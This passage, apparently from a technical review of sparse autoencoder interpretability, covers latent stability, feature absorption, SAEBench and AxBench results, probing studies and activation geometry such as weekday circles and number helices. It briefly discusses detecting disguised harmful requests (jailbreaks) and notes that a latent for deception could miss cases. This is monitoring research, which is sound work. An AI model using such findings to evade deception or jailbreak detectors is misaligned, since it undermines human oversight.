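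| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

ReLU autoencoders were the most repeatable but had the worst reconstructions. Better repeatability doesn't always require worse reconstruction, since JumpReLU reached the same explained variance as TopK with a third as many unstable latents, at a slightly higher L0. Repeatability also doesn't guarantee correctness, because PCA gives the same result every time but can't recover features in superposition.

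The unstable latents were less important to the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one for a fair comparison. Even then, removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones reduced it a lot. Unstable latents also tended to respond to fragments of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Longer training didn't eliminate unstable latents, which still made up about 8% of the total after 10 billion tokens.

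As a control, the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, although automated descriptions could still score well. Checking whether a latent reappears in a second run is therefore a useful test even when its description scores well.

The unstable latents differ between runs, but together their atoms span much the same subspace each time. The paper suggests that the runs pick different axes within this subspace. This is plausible, and curved features are one possible reason, since many sets of atoms can fit them equally well. The subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole activation space, compared with 80% for the stable atoms, so it can't be a single circle or sphere. The result also doesn't show that it is made up of many circles or spheres.

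### Splitting, and atoms made of other atoms

Larger dictionaries can also split a broad latent into several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues noted a broad San Francisco latent in one of their smaller dictionaries, while their largest had separate latents for particular places in the city. Feature splitting would be harmless if it only added detail, but it is more worrying if the broad latent disappears or the splitting never ends.

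Patrick Leask and others argued in 2025 that autoencoders don't find canonical units. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* summarises one part of their evidence: the features found vary with dictionary size, and latents from different dictionaries can be merged into one. Paulo and Belrose describe another part, the "meta" autoencoder, which takes the atoms of a first autoencoder as input and tries to rebuild each one from a small number of more basic directions. For example, an atom for the Golden Gate Bridge might be rebuilt from a direction for bridges and one for San Francisco. The meta autoencoder did split atoms into meaningful parts.

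This has at least two possible explanations. The model might represent the bridge as the sum of those two features, in which case the first dictionary merged them by mistake. Or the bridge might have its own direction, close to the directions of related things. A second autoencoder would find common parts in both cases, so the result shows that atoms overlap systematically but doesn't show which directions are basic.

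Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Peng and colleagues disagree. They think the atoms that separate into parts are blends, like "pet plus dog" in their earlier example, and that a large enough dictionary with enough active latents would contain the true features instead.

### Testing the atomic theory

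Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from the theorems described earlier: common features in a small dictionary should persist in larger ones, dictionaries trained on different data should share features, and large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. They tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as dictionary size grew.

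The researchers counted an atom as persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% of atoms persisted for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron. When they retrained these dictionaries with 128 active latents instead of 32, the shares fell to 59% for Gemini and 64% for Nemotron.

The results for other sizes were less impressive, but they are easier to understand when compared with the agreement between two runs of the same size. These figures are for Gemini.

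| Latents | Matched in a second run | Matched in every larger dictionary | Number of persistent atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% | 303 |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% | 2,974 |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% | 15,881 |

At 32,768 latents, nearly half of the atoms had no match in a dictionary of the same size, so a larger dictionary could hardly be expected to match many more. The share of persistent atoms falls at this size, but their number keeps growing, as the theory predicts. In the larger dictionaries, the persistent atoms were mostly the ones that fire more often. This fits the seed studies, in which common features tend to reappear and rare ones often don't.

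Dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. The principal components of the same collections shared at most 15%, and usually about 1%. The higher autoencoder figures need some caution because only two of the ten pairs of collections had no texts in common, and one of the five collections contained all the others. PCA was applied to the same overlapping collections, so the overlap doesn't explain the difference between the methods. However, PCA is a weak baseline because its axes can rotate freely among directions of similar variance.

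**General and specific features.** For the third prediction, the researchers looked for the best single latent for each category in three hierarchies: first letters of words, cities by country and continent, and biological species. Dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents had the highest average F1 at every level, from the most general to the most specific.

The parent feature for words beginning with "a" can disappear and return. The table gives the share of words on which the general "a" latent fired.

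| Latents | Active at once | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the medium-sized dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" replaced the general "a" latent, and each of their atoms contained part of the "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the general latent reappeared, and the atoms of the specific latents no longer contained part of that direction.

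Dictionary size probably isn't the cause of this result. The two largest dictionaries were also the only ones with 128 active latents, and when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results on synthetic data. This is encouraging for autoencoders because the limit is easy to change. The return of parent features is therefore weak evidence for the prediction that larger dictionaries bring them back.

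In the city test, no dictionary of any size reliably detected a city's continent from its name alone, so the researchers used the question "what continent is [city] in" instead. The continent feature may therefore be present only when the text includes a question about the continent.

### Whole texts and single tokens

It is uncertain how much of this applies to activations inside a language model. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

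There are good reasons to expect differences between text embeddings and residual-stream activations. An embedding model's output summarizes a text, and training places related texts, such as a question and its answer, close together. People usually compare these vectors by cosine or dot product, which may lead the model to store concepts as directions. A residual-stream activation also has to hold the token's position, its spelling, the grammar around it and intermediate results for later layers. Many of the unstable latents in GPT-2 responded to word fragments and punctuation, which matter less in a summary.

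Embeddings also seem easier to reconstruct. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that dictionaries of 6,144 latents, with 16 active at a time, left about 21% of the variance unexplained in embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts. The formula for GPT-4 gives 42% for a dictionary more than 20 times larger with twice as many active latents. Part of the gap may come from the narrow subject matter, since abstracts from one field differ less from each other than arbitrary texts do.

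The two kinds of data look similar in repeatability, however. Two Gemini runs agreed on 87% of atoms at 4,096 latents and 54% at 32,768, and GPT-2's average of 75% at 16,384 falls between them. The Pythia figure of 42% at 32,768 is lower, but that test also required the encoder vectors to match. These comparisons are rough because the models differ in width and the autoencoders in sparsity. They suggest that instability isn't limited to token activations, and that common features would probably persist across dictionary sizes in token activations too.

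It is harder to guess what would happen to rare features, or in dictionaries as large as those for Claude and GPT-4, which are more than 100 times larger than any that Peng and colleagues trained. If every model used the same atoms, dictionaries for different models should also agree. The Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries have 131,072 latents each, but only about 11,000 (8%) had matching activity, with a correlation of at least 0.7. These include latents for trade tariffs, comments in source code and species of milkvetch, so the agreement goes well beyond broad topics.

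## Tests against labelled concepts

Two dictionaries can contain matching latents for trade tariffs even if both latents fail to fire on half the texts about tariffs. To check whether a latent fires when it should, researchers need texts that are already labelled.

Researchers usually start with a concept, such as whether a product review is positive, and a set of labelled examples. They pick the latent whose average strength differs most between the two classes, or the best k latents, and measure how well these separate new examples. They then compare this with a simple supervised method, such as a logistic probe on the whole activation. The probe has an advantage because training can fit thousands of weights to the labels. But if the model has a feature for the concept and the autoencoder found it, one latent should perform almost as well. If none does, the autoencoder may have missed the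 feature, the model may have no single feature for the concept, or the probe may rely on a shortcut in the data.

The labels are nearly always yes or no, so a dictionary that splits the circle of weekdays into seven latents would pass such tests easily.

### A latent that skips "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used the first letter of a word as their concept because its labels are indisputable. They gave Gemma-2-2b a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. They trained a logistic probe for each letter and picked the latent whose encoder vector was closest in direction to the probe. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, these latents did worse than the probes. At low L0 they rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while at high L0 they missed few of the right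 words but fired on many wrong ones.

Latent 6510 in layer 3 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words, but not on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction (5 × 0.12 = 0.6).

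The researchers then removed latents one at a time and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to the other letters. On "short", removing latent 1085 had a much larger effect than removing any other latent, but hardly any effect if they took the S direction out of its atom beforehand. So the model uses the S direction on "short", but the atom for that word has absorbed it, as "Paris" absorbed "city" in the earlier example. Absorption also occurred in a toy model with four perpendicular features and four latents when one feature appeared only together with another, so it requires neither superposition nor a shortage of latents.

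To count such cases, the researchers first collect the latents that help to classify a letter, adding them one at a time as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This way, a harmless split into one latent for "L" and another for "l" doesn't count as a failure. Next they look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the collected latents activate. A word counts as absorbed if removing one particular latent has by far the largest effect and that latent's atom has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

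Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They consider their count conservative because it leaves out words where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. But the cosine condition is lenient. About one in nine random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b would meet it, so most of the evidence has to come from the removal step. That step stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt. The first-letter task is still used, for example in *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an autoencoder for hierarchical features.

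Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. A latent that seems to track deception could fail to activate on some kinds of deception, and nobody would notice this by reading the texts that activate it most.

### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined a version of the absorption test with seven other measures.

| Measure | Procedure |
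|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with their reconstructions and compare the model's prediction loss |
| Automated interpretability | Let a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Predict a label, such as a text's language or topic, from the best one, two or five latents |
| Absorption | Look for words whose first letter the main latents miss and other latents cover |
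| RAVEL | Copy latent strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris"; the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French |
| Unlearning | Push biology latents to negative values; the model should fail questions on hazardous biology but not on other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a probe on data where profession and gender go together, switch off the gender latents, and see if the probe gets better at profession |
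| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off the latents for one class; only the probe for that class should get worse |

Karvonen and colleagues applied these measures to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Autoencoders that reconstructed activations well didn't reliably score well on the other measures. At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, although TopK and BatchTopK had better reconstruction. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability, but in most designs they also had more absorption and lower SCR scores. Karvonen and colleagues suspect the cause is feature splitting, which the nested groups of a Matryoshka autoencoder limit. No single L0 was best on every measure, and they suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

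Some of these results depend on the model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics only weakly.

SAEBench mainly compares autoencoders with each other, and simple baselines beat them on several of its tasks. On RAVEL, a supervised method trained to make the same edits scored 0.87, while BatchTopK autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 in tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

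### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with other methods on 500 concepts. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each one had a latent that supposedly represented it. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept, and the Gemma models' ordinary answers served as texts without it. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. The test texts included hard cases that used a related word in a different sense.

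For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. For steering, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions, usually by adding a direction to the activations. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and then scored the answers to the other half.

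The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes small added matrices) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
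| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

In detection, using the training labels to choose the latent closes about nine tenths of the gap between autoencoders and the mean difference. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from descriptions that don't fit their latents, rather than a lack of suitable latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions, which come from the website Neuronpedia, tend to name particular words and miss abstract concepts. The task also seems too easy to separate good methods from very good ones. A classifier that uses only word counts scored 0.914.

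The steering results are worse for autoencoders. Better labels don't help, since the latent that detects a concept best steers slightly worse than the one chosen by description. The linear probe detects concepts almost perfectly but steers worse than either, which fits the earlier finding that a probe's weights can differ a lot from the change in activation when the concept is present. The mean difference beats the autoencoder's latent on 59% of concepts but is still far behind prompting, so the benchmark also counts against steering by adding a fixed direction in general.

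Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to autoencoders. When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, steering came close to the LoRA score. That is a large improvement, but LoRA was well behind prompting in AxBench. The procedure also uses labels, so it gives up part of what makes autoencoders attractive. Even without its supervised parts, it found latents that produced the concepts in their labels.

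### Probing on 113 datasets

Autoencoders might do better where supervised methods struggle, such as when there are only ten training examples or many wrong labels. In these cases, a probe on thousands of entries can easily fit noise, while a probe on a few meaningful latents might not. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The tasks ranged from easy, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to hard, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page.

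The autoencoder probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the classes. The researchers compared it with five methods that used the activations of Gemma-2-9b directly: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data, once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. The difference shows whether autoencoder probes add anything to the standard methods, and selecting on validation data avoids using the test results to choose the best method.

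With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an autoencoder probe was the best candidate on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. They didn't help when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class as rare as 5%. They also showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression with up to half the labels flipped.

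Autoencoder probes also tended to generalise worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one of eight such tests, one latent recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase. A person reading its description ("mentions of living rooms") would probably have expected it to work in both languages.

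Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain it. In their tests, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes beat the baseline rose from 2% to 20% with this pooling, when the baseline used only the last token. The share fell to 9% when the baseline also had a learned way of combining tokens.

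### Harmful intent

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a practical task. They wanted to detect users who ask a chat model for something harmful, including when they disguise the request with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards). They counted a request as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. They also built harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contains. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections, with different jailbreaks and disguises.

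Linear probes on the whole activation were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompts. A single latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. The autoencoders had seen little chat text, so the team trained them further on chat conversations, which closed about half the gap.

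The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which doesn't require any single latent to match the concept. These probes were also significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore left at least part of the useful information in the reconstruction error, not just spread it over too many latents.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many smaller concepts and the autoencoder is working as intended. Or the concept may exist and the autoencoder learned it badly. They concluded that either way, the autoencoder isn't the right tool for this task. Because of this result, AxBench and the study of 113 datasets, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They doubt that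 autoencoders will transform interpretability and suspect that the field has invested too much in them, though they don't consider them useless. Their choice of priorities seems reasonable, but it rests on tasks for which someone already had labels.

### Scores for dictionaries that learned little

These scores mean little unless we know what a poor dictionary would score. One control trains the autoencoder on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Heap and others reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable latents in such networks too, which fits the GPT-2 control in the previous section. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so a latent can respond to one word and have a good description. That description reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned.

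Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model but kept parts of the autoencoder random. In one version they fixed every atom at its random starting direction. In another they fixed the encoder vectors, which largely determine the texts on which each latent fires. In a "soft-frozen" version the atoms could move, but their cosine with the starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more. The table compares these versions with fully trained autoencoders on the scores the paper emphasises.

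| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores for explained variance and causal editing come from the soft-frozen version, in which atoms can still learn a lot. Each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. An atom that starts nearly perpendicular to a feature can therefore end up 53 degrees from it, with a cosine of 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

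In the fully frozen versions, explained variance fell to about 0.6 and the causal editing score to between 0.57 and 0.63, so trained directions do matter for reconstruction and editing. Sparse probing separates trained from untrained versions by only a few points. With frozen atoms, the best single latent scored 0.70, the same as in a fully trained autoencoder with the same L0, probably because the encoder could still learn when each latent should fire. With a frozen encoder it scored 0.65, which is also what Karvonen and colleagues measured for single entries of the raw activation vector in the same layer. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a labelled concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders.

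### Are the benchmarks reliable?

Chanin examined six measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). Five came from the original SAEBench, and the sixth was a later addition based on the 113 datasets. He repeated each measure on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared three kinds of measure with the truth on synthetic data.

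SCR and TPP failed badly. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. On synthetic data, Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the true features, and SCR at its standard setting ranked it below 11 of 35 trained ones. TPP at its standard setting had almost no correlation with how well the atoms matched the true features (−0.03). Chanin recommends using neither. SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka autoencoders came first in SAEBench, so those two results are now weak evidence in their favour.

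The other measures are usable but less precise than people assume. In the original sparse-probing test with one latent, two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the frozen comparison. The version with 113 datasets needs a difference of only 0.004, and Chanin found it the most reliable of all, but even it had trouble separating variants of the same design. Sparse-probing scores also approach their maximum before the atoms closely match the true features. In the synthetic test with 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, while the average cosine between atoms and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

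Nobody can check interpretability scores or RAVEL against known features in this way, because both need real language. Smith and colleagues found a separate weakness in the interpretability score, which usually averages over randomly chosen latents. A latent that fires on one token in ten then counts the same as one that fires on one in a million, so an autoencoder can score well even if the latents that fire most often are uninterpretable. They suggest weighting each latent by how often it fires.

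These problems concern small differences between autoencoders, so they do not explain the autoencoders' poor results against supervised methods. In AxBench, prompting scores more than five times as high as an autoencoder's latent.

### Concepts nobody has labelled

The main reply is that these tests use autoencoders for the wrong task. If someone can already name a concept and collect examples of it, a supervised method will usually be better. *Position* argues that autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. As evidence, it points out that the negative results come from probing and steering, which start from a known concept, while the positive results tend to involve finding something new. That is a fair description of the record, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been, because the results were sorted this way after they were known.

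Some of the better examples come from the negative studies. Smith and colleagues used latents to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have used these differences as a shortcut, so they removed them before the main experiment. This probably helped the linear probes, but the autoencoders' contribution is not included in the final comparison.

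Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one of the best latents for telling them apart fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent kept firing on sentences that were labelled grammatical but were plainly ungrammatical. A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences contradicted 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than a logistic probe trained on the faulty labels. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences.

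In both cases the researchers later found the same problem without an autoencoder. In one, they listed the sentences on which a logistic probe disagreed with the CoLA labels. In the other, they ran a probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text to see where it was most active. This weakens the claim that autoencoders are necessary, though the researchers first found both problems with autoencoders, and it is easier to check for a problem you already suspect. Autoencoders also have the advantage that public latents come with descriptions, and a set of latents can reveal several independent patterns, while a probe gives only one direction.

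The controls with random parts matter less for this kind of use. If a latent suggests that ChatGPT's texts end in full stops, anyone can check by counting the full stops, so it makes no difference whether the model uses the latent's direction. The controls matter a great deal when the aim is to discover what the model represents, because there is no such independent check.

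## Shapes measured in activations

To see how a model arranges the values of a concept, researchers collect activations for all the values and look at where the points lie. Tests with yes-or-no labels can't show this arrangement. Researchers have found circles, helices, simplices and a fractal. A shape on a plot needs further checks, because the plotting method can produce curves by itself and a model's activations can form a shape that the model doesn't use in its computation.

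### Circles of weekdays and months

Real data never exactly meet the definition of an irreducible feature that Engels and colleagues proposed, one that can't be split into simpler parts. For a cloud of points in a plane, they therefore measure two quantities:

- **Separability index.** Rotate the plane and measure, at each angle, how many bits of information one coordinate gives about the other. The index is the smallest value. It is zero if the cloud splits into independent parts.
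- **Mixture index.** Find the straight line that has the most points very close to it, within a tenth of the typical distance from the line. The index is the share of points in that band. It is high if one coordinate is usually switched off.

An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

To find candidates, they grouped the atoms of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity. If an autoencoder covers a circle with many atoms, neighbouring atoms point in similar directions, so the atoms should end up in one group. They then rebuilt activations from one group of latents at a time and applied PCA. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two indices. The weekdays and months lay in order around circles in both GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B. The circles usually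 appeared in the second and third principal components. The first measured intensity, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

The order is unlikely to be due to chance, because seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways and twelve months in about 20 million, ignoring the starting point and direction. The weekday cloud is still far from ideal. Its separability index was 0.95 bits, but its mixture index was 0.475, so nearly half of the points lay close to a single line. Most other groups scored worse on both indices.

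Engels and colleagues also ran a version of the continuity test that Olah had suggested. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" towards Sunday, which favours a single continuous feature. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or were missed in the search.

### Calculating with the circle

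A circle would be convenient for calendar arithmetic, since adding days corresponds to rotating around it. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, which is no better than guessing.

Engels and colleagues then edited the circle in the two larger models. At the token for the day, they took the first five principal components and trained a linear map from these to the point (cos θ, sin θ) for that day. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and replaced everything else in it with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than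 copying only the five components, but that comparison is biased in favor of the circle edit, because copying the components left the rest of Monday's activation in place. In Mistral, they also moved the point inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

The fit of the linear map is weak evidence on its own. Once centred, the averages for the seven days span at most six dimensions, so a map from five dimensions could explain about five sixths of the variance even with the days shuffled. The interventions are better evidence, and so is a check using the plane found from the autoencoder's atoms at layer 8 of Mistral. Edits in that plane were slightly weaker than edits with the map trained at the same layer. At layer 6, edits in the plane still worked, but edits with the layer 8 map had no effect.

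These edits show that the model reads the day from the circle, but not how it does the addition. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than rotating anything around the calendar.

They first found that the model combines its two inputs in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token. A circle for the answer appears at that token only in layers 22 to 25. They then copied the part of the activation that holds the sum from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers worked at least 40% of the time. In the other direction, copying from the August question into an addition made the model output 14 or, oddly, 114 in more than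 60% of cases. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. In that layer's MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, did the addition for all the tasks.

The two results are compatible. Engels and colleagues edited the day where it enters the calculation, and a different day changes the answer however the model adds. The later work shows that, at least for this model, a circular representation does not imply circular arithmetic.

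### Numbers on a helix

The numbers themselves have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, recorded the activations of the open model GPT-J for the numbers 0 to 360 and looked for periodic patterns. They found strong ones with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component for 0 to 99 was roughly a straight line. They combined these into a generalised helix, in which the activation for a number a is a linear function of

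a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The number 37 is seven tenths of the way around the circle with period 10, which gives its last digit, and 37 hundredths of the way around the circle with period 100. To add 25, a model can move another half turn around the first circle. That ends at 1.2 turns, the position for 2, which is the last digit of 62. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all add this way.

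The helix was tested by giving the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the activation at that number with the fitted helix point for the right one. The score is how much this raised the model's output for the correct answer, at the layer where it raised it most. For comparison, the test was repeated with the true activation, with its first nine principal components, and with a polynomial fit of the same size as the helix.

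| Task | True activation | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix keeps most of what the model uses and does better than the first nine principal components, even though no other nine directions keep more variance. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement of the numbers. But the helix does worse than PCA on three tasks and only ties with a polynomial on division, so models seem to store more about a number than its place on the helix.

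### Simplices and hierarchies

Some categories, such as dogs, cats and horses, have no natural order. If the points representing them are all equally far apart, they form a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four and a shape with k − 1 dimensions for k categories. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), earlier research showed that the categories in classification networks move to the corners of a simplex at the final layer. Later work derived a similar geometry for language models by treating next-token prediction as a kind of classification.

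Kiho Park and others proposed in 2024 that each level of a concept hierarchy adds a vector perpendicular to those of the levels above it. If "animal" has the vector a, then "mammal" is a + m and "dog" is a + m + d. Moving from "mammal" to "dog" then does not change the component along the "animal" direction.

Neither shape conflicts with the idea that each feature is one direction. Engels and colleagues count a simplex with one active category at a time as reducible. Both patterns can also arise from random vectors. In thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular and random points are nearly equidistant, so unrelated vectors form an almost regular simplex. If several vectors share a common part and differ at random, their offsets from the average are also nearly perpendicular to that average. A convincing test therefore has to show that real categories fit the pattern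 better than random groups of words.

### Belief states

The most intricate shape comes from small transformers trained on artificial sequences. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and others generated the sequences with hidden Markov processes, which jump at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best track the probability of each hidden state. With three states, the probabilities add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new token moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For a process called Mess3, the reachable points form a fractal.

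Shai and others calculated this fractal from the process and then found a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream in which the activations closely matched it. Because the theory specified the shape in detail, a coincidence is much less likely than with a rough circle. Networks with a better match also had a lower prediction loss, but this correlation doesn't show that the output depends on the fractal.

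*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a second fractal in transformers trained on Mess3. It appears after the attention step and before the MLP, and its structure is markedly different from that of the belief states. Attention builds it by adding three vectors with weights that fade with distance, and only the final layer matches the theory. This is a reason for caution about reading too much into intricate patterns. It is unclear how far these findings carry over to language, where nobody knows the hidden process or can calculate the expected shape from it.

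### Patterns among the atoms

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how the atoms of a dictionary are arranged relative to each other at three scales. At the smallest scale, groups of four atoms form parallelograms, like "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" in word embeddings. The parallelograms became much cleaner when the researchers removed distracting directions such as word length. At the middle scale, latents that fire on the same texts have atoms in the same region, and the atoms for mathematics and code form a "lobe". At the largest scale, the cloud of atoms is stretched more in some directions than in others, most strongly in middle layers.

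The lobes are much more pronounced than random geometry would produce, but the autoencoder may have created part of the effect. In the synthetic tests described earlier, atoms absorbed pieces of features that tend to occur together, which also makes the atoms of related latents more similar.

### Why curves arise

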